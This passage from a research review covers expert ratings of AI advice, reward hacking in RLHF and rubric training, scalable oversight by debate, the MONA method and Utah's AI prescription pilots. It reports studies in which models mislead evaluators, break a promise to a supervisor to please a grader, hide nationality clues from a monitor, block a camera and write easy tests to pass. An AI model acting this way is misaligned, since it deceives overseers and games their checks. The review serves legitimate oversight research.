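The evidence from social science was more mixed at first. *The AI interviewer* (2026) cites a study in which LLMs predicted the results of 276 economic field experiments with about 78% accuracy. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) adds that such predictions had blind spots involving gender, ethnicity or social norms. *The AI interviewer* also cites a study in which GPT-4 took the place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which an effect depends on another factor.

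Experts' weakness at predicting interactions matters for advice. A forecaster who correctly predicted the average effect of GPT-4's advice on Kenyan businesses would still have missed the harm to weaker firms.

A common objection to tests of LLM predictions is that the model may have read the results during training. To address this, Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six newer models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after each model's training data ended. The models had to predict the size of each effect without web access.

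Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies between people. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast would have given a median error of 0.082. Astra's average squared error was also 47% lower than it would have been if it had always predicted zero, a rule that was more accurate than human experts in Bowen's nudge studies. This suggests that AI may now be better than most individual experts at estimating how large an effect will be, but no human forecasters answered Vivalt's questions, and the studies were different from Bowen's.

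The models were also fairly good at judging their own uncertainty. For each prediction, they gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the six models' ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. But Vivalt could use only results that matched a question in the study's plan, and well-documented studies may be easier to predict.

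On political forecasting, Vivalt cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which reported in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that uses questions about future events.

### What this implies for ratings of AI advice

None of these forecasting studies asked experts to rate AI advice, so applying their results to such ratings is an inference. If Kahneman and Klein are right, experts should be good at catching known errors and dangerous omissions, such as a prescription for a drug the patient is allergic to, or an answer that doesn't tell someone with a suspected stroke to go to the hospital. The link between these mistakes and harm is regular, and the profession has already learned it, so the rater only has to recognize the mistake.

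In the heart study by Hemingway and colleagues, the panel's ratings predicted outcomes for procedures that many trials had already tested. But the Israeli physicians probably never checked for invented references, and reviewers of the Kenyan records often disagreed about which visits contained errors. Experts are likely to catch a known error only if they look for it and have the information they need.

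Experts will probably do worse at ranking several acceptable options. The differences between such options tend to be small, and the best choice may depend on facts about the person that the written advice leaves out. Experts' choices between pairs of published AI methods were close to random, which supports this. The key-pressing experiment is evidence against it, because the experts' average forecast ranked the incentives well. But those experts had three results to guide them, and all the incentives applied to the same simple task.

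Delayed effects should be the hardest to predict, because experts get the least feedback on them. A doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who didn't return. The history of flecainide supports this, but the forecasting studies offer little direct evidence. The gym forecasters predicted attendance only during the four weeks of each program, while Milkman and colleagues found that just 8% of the programs had a measurable effect afterward. Researchers could test this by asking raters how likely advice is to succeed after two weeks and after a year, then comparing both predictions with the results.

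## What happens when AI systems are trained to earn expert approval?

Developers use ratings to train AI systems as well as to test them. Training makes the kinds of answers that raters approve of more common, including those they approve of by mistake. Ratings can therefore be a worse guide to quality after training than before it.

### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. First, people judge a sample of a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. In the last step, which repeats many times, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

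Rubric-based training replaces the reward model with a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an LLM write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, and another LLM graded them against the criteria. In one version, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Training then made answers that scored above the average for their question more likely, and the others less likely.

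Both methods can fail if the reward model or grader scores advice differently than experts would, or if the experts are wrong about what works.

### What selection does by itself

The simplest way to use a rating is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each rating is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that in this case:

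expected quality = rating × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of 2, their variances are 1 and 4. Quality then accounts for a fifth of the variance in ratings, and the ratings have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated of 100 answers scores about 5.6 above the mean. About 1.1 of that, or a fifth, comes from quality, and the other 4.5 comes from error in the answer's favor.

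| Answers to choose from | Score of the best-rated answer | Its expected quality | Quality of the truly best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

When the top-rated answer is chosen from more candidates, its rating overstates its quality by more, but its quality still rises. Selection also makes ratings less useful for comparing the remaining answers. The correlation between rating and quality is 0.45 across all answers but only about 0.15 among the top-rated 1%, because those answers have similar ratings while their quality varies almost as much as it does across all answers.

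### How training differs from picking the best

Unlike picking the best of 100 answers, training changes the model itself, so a feature that earns a slightly higher score can become more common with each round. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have a confident tone that raters mistake for competence, and each round of training makes such answers 1.5 times as likely. After five rounds, 76% of the answers would have that tone.

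Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, it is:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of (new probability / old probability) and the trait

In a small simulated system that rewarded only quality, a trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common if it tended to accompany good answers, and less common if it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not become more common.

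Training can therefore amplify any fault that tends to accompany high ratings, if the model sometimes commits it. It also does not penalize faults that raters ignore. The Israeli physicians were as satisfied with answers that contained invented references as with other answers, so training on their ratings would not have discouraged such references.

### Over-optimization

In the example of the 100 answers, quality kept rising as the choice got wider. With actual reward models, pushing for ever higher scores can eventually make quality fall, whether developers train a model or simply pick its best-rated answers. To measure this without paying for huge numbers of human ratings, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then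 fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. This is called over-optimization. When they simply picked the best of n answers, the large model's score followed the curve:

score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

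Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues think it happened mainly because the answers became unlike those the smaller models had learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the original sample, a reward model may keep rewarding length after added length stops improving the answers.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because of the models' age. It also covered only the first of the two possible failures, since the large model's score counted as the truth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with newer models and asked how much the amount of feedback matters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in line with:

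√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and K (roughly d squared) is how far developers let the model move from its starting point. Increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Letting the model move further than the data support brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among random normal draws with noisy feedback, much like the example of the 100 answers.

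### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Rubrics have the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions with either a weak or a strong LLM as the grader, and checked the grading with a panel of three leading models. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. During training, however, the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the weak grader that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

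A better grader did not solve the whole problem. When a model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred it to the untrained model, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so a more careful grader couldn't fix this.

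*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. Rubric training raised a small model's score on the usual criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, such as stating clearly that the user needs emergency care.

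The cause was largely how the rubric added up points. Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore gain more by mentioning extra items than it lost by leaving out the most important advice. When the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit only if an answer met the whole group, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

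*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't show that patients would have been harmed, because AI judges did all the scoring. The effect also varied by subject. Judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but they almost always preferred the trained model for creative and other writing.

### Research plans that experts preferred

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a model to write research plans. An LLM extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, and a copy of the original model graded the plans. For each of 100 goals, three machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training.

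The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This is better evidence than a rise in the training score, because the experts took no part in the training. But nobody carried out any of the plans, so the preference doesn't show whether they work. The experts also predicted which plan would lead to better results, and chose the trained model's 73.4% of the time. In the Stanford studies, though, reviewers' predictions of how well research ideas would work barely correlated with the later results.

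Some of the experts' other answers are less encouraging. They judged the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 43.7%.

Goel and colleagues also saw over-optimization begin. After about 120 training steps, the plans' scores from the training grader were still rising, but those from a stronger model had stopped improving. The researchers used the version from step 100.

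### When approval rises more than correctness

A more direct test compares what people approve with what is correct, using questions with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about long stories and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program, and did not know whether it came from the model before or after training. After training, correctness barely changed, but evaluators approved more answers and made more mistakes in judging them.

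| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each story question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The evaluators were experienced readers and programming students rather than leading specialists, and more time would probably have helped them.

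The study has a serious weakness, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model received no story at all, so it couldn't recognize the right answer, and the model in training could rarely work it out. Training could therefore reward little except how convincing an answer sounded.

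They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer base model and giving both models the full stories. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The programming result could still hold, although the software had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The original study is good evidence of what can happen when the reward can't depend on correctness, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

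### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn to act on what it expects the grader to reward. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because the model then behaves just like one that follows their intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

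The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The models also increasingly sided with the grader in tests of harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others.

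These results come from coding tasks, automated graders and versions of o3 that OpenAI hadn't trained for safety, so they don't show that a released chatbot would behave the same way when doctors rate its advice. But if a model's advice did depend on its prediction of what raters would approve, the advice would be no better than the raters' judgment wherever their approval didn't match the results, and more tests scored by the same raters wouldn't reveal the problem.

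### When feedback makes answers more accurate

Several studies have found that training on judgments of quality also improves accuracy on questions with checkable answers. Gunjal and colleagues tested models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A model trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on an LLM's overall ratings. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training on science questions raised a small model's GPQA-Diamond score from 41.1% to 44.7%. But training on medical rubrics lowered the score on the MedQA medical exam questions from 65.2% to 62.6%.

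Ratings and correctness can also rise together. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) reports that training a small model increased both the share of questions it answered correctly and clinicians' ratings of its explanations. Clinicians' ratings for accuracy and completeness also rose where the trained model corrected an earlier mistake. In *ClinAlign* (2026), models trained on rubrics edited by doctors did better than models trained on the unedited drafts, mainly on HealthBench and a general test of helpfulness, but scores for medical reasoning changed little.

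At a minimum, raters need enough information to tell whether an answer is right, as the repeated story experiment showed. Reference answers also help. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using rubrics written by an LLM, it scored 32.0% on HealthBench if the LLM had no reference answers and 35.9% if it did, which is about as well as with rubrics written by physicians (34.8%).

Raters also need to see the model's current answers, not only those it wrote before training. Gao and colleagues calculated that regularly collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model should reduce the damage from over-optimization. This would not remove the ordinary noise in the ratings or correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

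People who rate advice often don't know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and Liu (2025) argue in *RLHS* that raters have to predict the results of advice when they rate it immediately, and that the AI's answer can distort their prediction. Their method shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. Models trained this way did better on tests of truthfulness than models trained with ordinary RLHF.

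Simulating outcomes is much cheaper than following real people, but the results can reflect only the information built into the simulator. In 1988, a simulation based on most cardiologists' beliefs would probably have shown patients doing well on flecainide.

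## What does the gap mean for overseeing AI that knows more than its judges?

Experts make mistakes even in judging advice that they could have written themselves. Judging gets harder when an AI system knows more than they do, or when its work is too long for anyone to check. Scalable oversight is a group of methods meant to let people correctly judge AI work that they could not do or check unaided. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on questions with known answers, but the results of advice may take years to appear.

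### Ways to help a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. The idea depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. For example, if one system recommended a drug for a patient over 75, its opponent could point out that the only trial excluded people that old. The judge would only need to be able to look up the trial, not to have known about it already.

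AI-written critiques are simpler than debate, because one system answers and another only looks for faults in the answer. The two methods can overlap. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a second criticizes it, and the first replies before a judge decides.

People can also break a task into parts small enough to check. A reviewer who can't judge a whole treatment plan may still be able to check each dose and confirm that each cited study exists. Checking the citations would have caught the invented references in the Israeli study. But checking each part can miss a mistake in the conclusion drawn from them. The separate facts behind prescribing flecainide were true, yet the conclusion that the drug would save lives was wrong.

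Researchers can test whether such methods work through "sandwiching", which uses a model that knows more than the non-expert participants but less than specialists. The participants do a task with the model's help, and the researchers score their answers against the specialists'. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), participants questioned an imperfect model in conversation. This worked "surprisingly well", though not perfectly, on two difficult sets of questions.

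### What the debate experiments found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Other judges had a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in half of the sessions and the false one in the rest.

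| Who judged | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with confident votes counting more | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

All the gains from debate in the table are statistically significant, while Claude Sonnet 4's loss could be due to chance. But with about 90 individual judges, the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The judges in the debate group also started below 50%, so any who guessed both times would have tended to improve without learning anything. The group with one adviser could not have improved this way.

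An earlier experiment supports the result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who began with mainstream views. These comparisons understate how useful a single adviser would be, since a real one would presumably be right more than half the time. But they show how easily a capable adviser can mislead people when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites research in which judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

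It is less clear whether these methods will keep up as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the AI being overseen grew stronger. Training with debate has also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced reward hacking (earning high rewards in ways the designers wouldn't want) and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

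### Judging advice before anyone knows the result

Carro and colleagues could say that judges improved because they knew which statements were true. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply such methods to advice:

1. Researchers show that an oversight method works by comparing judges' verdicts with answers known to be right.
2. For much advice, nobody knows the right answer when the verdict is due, so researchers use expert opinion as the reference.
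3. Experts sometimes share an error.
4. A method can therefore score well by reproducing the experts' judgment, errors included, and the test won't reveal it.

Suppose a panel is right about 80 of 100 pieces of advice. One oversight method copies the panel's verdicts. Another gets the same 80 right and corrects half of the panel's 20 errors. The copying method scores 100% against the panel's verdicts, but 80% against what happened to the people who followed the advice. The better method scores 90% on both measures.

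*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point more generally. By definition, people struggle to evaluate the tasks that need scalable oversight, so they also struggle to verify that an oversight method has worked.

Researchers may not need known answers every time. If debate helps people find the truth when researchers can check it, it's reasonable to think it may also help when they can't. But its benefits already vary a lot between judges, as the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest. Debate can also bring out only evidence that exists. In 1988, neither side could have cited the trial that showed flecainide was killing patients. A good opponent could still have pointed out that no adequate trial had tested whether the drug saved lives, and a sensible judge might then have called the treatment unproven. Debate could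 therefore help show that a question is unanswered, even when it can't supply the answer.

The claim that nobody knows the right answer in time is also too broad, because a program passes or fails its tests within minutes and a math pupil gets the next question right or wrong. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Their evidence for open-ended tasks is that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. The reviewers may well have been right, but this example also illustrates the difficulty, because it uses expert opinion to measure success at open-ended research.

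Experts do share errors, as the reversals of established medical practices show. Such errors are probably less common where many trials have tested the advice, so the argument is strongest for advice whose results come late and that has little earlier evidence behind it. Even there, it shows only that a test against expert opinion can't distinguish a method that copies experts' errors from one that finds the truth. It doesn't show that every method copies those errors.

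### Is it enough to catch serious errors?

Perhaps oversight only has to stop advice that would do serious harm, not identify the best advice. Experts are probably good at this when the danger is well known. A pilot in Utah offers some practical support. The company Doctronic has used AI there to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Clinicians still had to authorize every request. When they disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" or lower.

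But a serious error can look like sound advice. Flecainide was a standard treatment, so a reviewer looking for dangerous prescriptions would have approved it. A reviewer might also have seen no harm in the ordinary suggestions, such as offering discounts, that may have hurt the weaker Kenyan firms.

Advice can also be harmless without helping. In the British study of personal advice, an automatic checker screened every message for harm, yet people who received advice on their problems felt no better weeks later than people who had chatted about a hobby. Having a reviewer catch serious errors is worthwhile because it makes AI advice safer in ways the profession already understands, but it doesn't show whether the advice works.

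### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In a newer pilot, Utah's regulator had to decide how much review is enough. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state is letting the company Nolla Health use AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

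| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case, afterward |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions, afterward |

Accounts of physician review in the Utah pilot differ. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, says two physicians approve each prescription in stage 1. Physicians then review cases at least weekly in stage 2 and a 10% sample each month in stage 3. They also review every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in stage 1, daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3.

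The company can move to the next stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. Before the launch, the company reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Agreement is a good test of whether the AI prescribes as physicians would, but none of the targets the company has described requires patients' skin to improve.

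This is a fairly small weakness for acne. The company chose the condition partly because decades of evidence support its treatments, so a physician's agreement is probably good evidence that a prescription will help. The same targets would be much less informative for a treatment with few trials.

Sample sizes also limit what the review can find. If 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. In stage 3, suppose the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were faulty. Physicians who checked a random 100 would have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the 10, though reviewing side effects would catch some of the faulty prescriptions.

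The advocacy group Public Citizen criticizes the relaxed review in such pilots, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board had recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state presents its permission as limited. Its agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and states that it isn't an endorsement of the technology.

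In the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, after safety. Checking safety first makes sense, provided the outcome results then affect how far the state relaxes review. Acne outcomes should be easy to measure, because Nolla's app already photographs patients' faces. The company could repeat the scan after three months and have dermatologists count the spots without knowing who had prescribed the treatment. For a fair comparison, it would randomly assign some patients to an ordinary visit.

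### Rewarding results instead of approval

If expert approval is an unreliable guide, developers could reward AI systems for measured results instead. Unlike RLHF, which teaches a model what raters approve of, this could teach it things no rater knows. With enough patients and a fair comparison, a model rewarded when patients survived could have learned not to recommend flecainide.

Many results are hard to use as rewards because they are rare, late or affected by things other than the advice. Rewarding a measurement also encourages a model to raise it by any available means. At Penda, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterward. A model rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could therefore learn to overprescribe, and one rewarded for patients' reports of recovery could learn to persuade people that they felt better.

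*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes this kind of gaming in a legal model whose reward depended on surface features of its answers. After training, the answers were longer and contained more citations and jargon, but they avoided committing to a conclusion. The reward didn't penalize this, so never committing was the best strategy. The training also raised a diagnostic score meant to catch the problem. This result is a warning about measures that stand in for outcomes, but it doesn't show that every outcome measure would fail so badly, because surface features are easier to fake than a recovery or a profit.

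### Approving one step at a time

An AI can game a measure over several steps. An AI health adviser could first lower a patient's expectations, then ask whether they felt better than expected. Each message might look harmless to a reviewer, but together they would produce a good score without improving the patient's health.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the reward for such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors an action according to:

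reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer estimates how useful each step will be. Training rewards the model according to that estimate, not the step's later results, so the model gains nothing by secretly setting up a later trick. It can still learn long plans, but only if each step seems worthwhile to the overseer.

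Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods on three artificial tasks.

| Task | What the model did after ordinary training | What it did after MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Wrote very easy tests and poor code that passed them | Wrote code that did better on separate, harder tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid clues to nationality in the summary and used them | Made decisions that did not depend on nationality |
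| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, which passed on the information without alerting the monitor. MONA is useful because it prevented this without anyone having to notice the trick.

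#### Why the overseer's foresight matters

A model trained with MONA learns to plan ahead only as well as its overseer can predict what will help. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who agreed with the players would have discouraged it.

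Developers can't fix this just by letting the overseer see the results. Farquhar and colleagues had a second, fixed model make a loan decision from the first model's summary, and they based approval on that decision. The first model again learned to pass on clues to nationality. A better forecaster can bring back the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden clues and correctly forecast a high reward, and an overseer who relied on the market would then approve the trick without understanding it.

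*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried the camera task with an overseer that had learned from examples. The best version never cheated by blocking the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the overseer's approval was perfect. This shows that a system can avoid cheating and still fail at the task. Heath attributes the low rate to very short training runs, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a well-trained system could do.

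MONA also doesn't help when a single action earns an undeserved reward, such as approval for a flattering reply. The RLHS method uses simulated outcomes to try to reduce that problem. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can reward multi-step tricks. They think it will be safer for future systems to rely on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, which they consider too weak to need it.

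Whether developers should reward AI advice for expert approval or for measured results depends on whether the greater danger is that experts misjudge the advice or that the model fakes the results. If experts predict results well and the model is capable of elaborate deception, rewarding approval is safer. If experts predict badly and the outcome is hard to fake, as death is, developers have more to gain from rewarding results. They could also use results to improve the overseers instead of to reward the model directly.

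### Calibrating judges on known results

A judge is well calibrated if advice they rate as 80% likely to succeed does so about 80% of the time. To check this, researchers could collect past cases with known results, hide the results and ask the judges to estimate the probability of success in each case.

The Brier score measures how close such forecasts come:

score = average of (stated probability − result)²

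The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a lower score is better. Suppose 70 of 100 past cases succeeded. A judge who says 70% every time gets a score of 0.21. This judge is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good advice from bad. The table shows the forecasts of a more useful judge.

| Stated chance of success | Cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 51 (85%) |
| 50% | 40 | 19 (48%) |

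This judge is slightly overconfident but gets a better score, about 0.18, because the forecasts separate stronger cases from weaker ones. Researchers could then treat the judge's "90%" as 85% and give more weight to judges with better scores. They would need many cases, since even 60 leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points around the 85%.

Judges' confidence can also help researchers decide which verdicts to trust. In the debate experiments, Carro and colleagues found that keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but fewer than 28% of the verdicts remained. The excluded cases would need more evidence or a later check of what happened. Confidence isn't always informative, as the social science forecasts showed, so researchers should check whether it predicts accuracy for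 each group of judges.

The choice of past cases matters as much as the scoring. With ordinary patient records, a judge can score well just by spotting which patients were only mildly ill. Randomized trials are better because the judge can be asked to predict which treatment worked better and by how much. The judge mustn't already know the results, so the trials should be unpublished, or too recent to be in an AI judge's training data.

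Calibration can also go out of date, since clear writing may be weaker evidence of good advice when an LLM wrote it. Researchers would need to include AI-written advice among the cases, repeat the calibration for new models, and keep following up a random sample of current cases to combine ratings with outcomes. But if developers keep adjusting the overseer to the results of the model's own advice, and train the model on the overseer's approval, they are indirectly rewarding results again, and the model may learn to game them.

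Researchers could test debate in the same way. Two AI systems would argue over which treatment did better in a finished trial whose result the judges didn't know. If judges who read the debates predicted the results better than judges who didn't, that would be evidence that debate helps people recognize advice that works, including where most experts are wrong.
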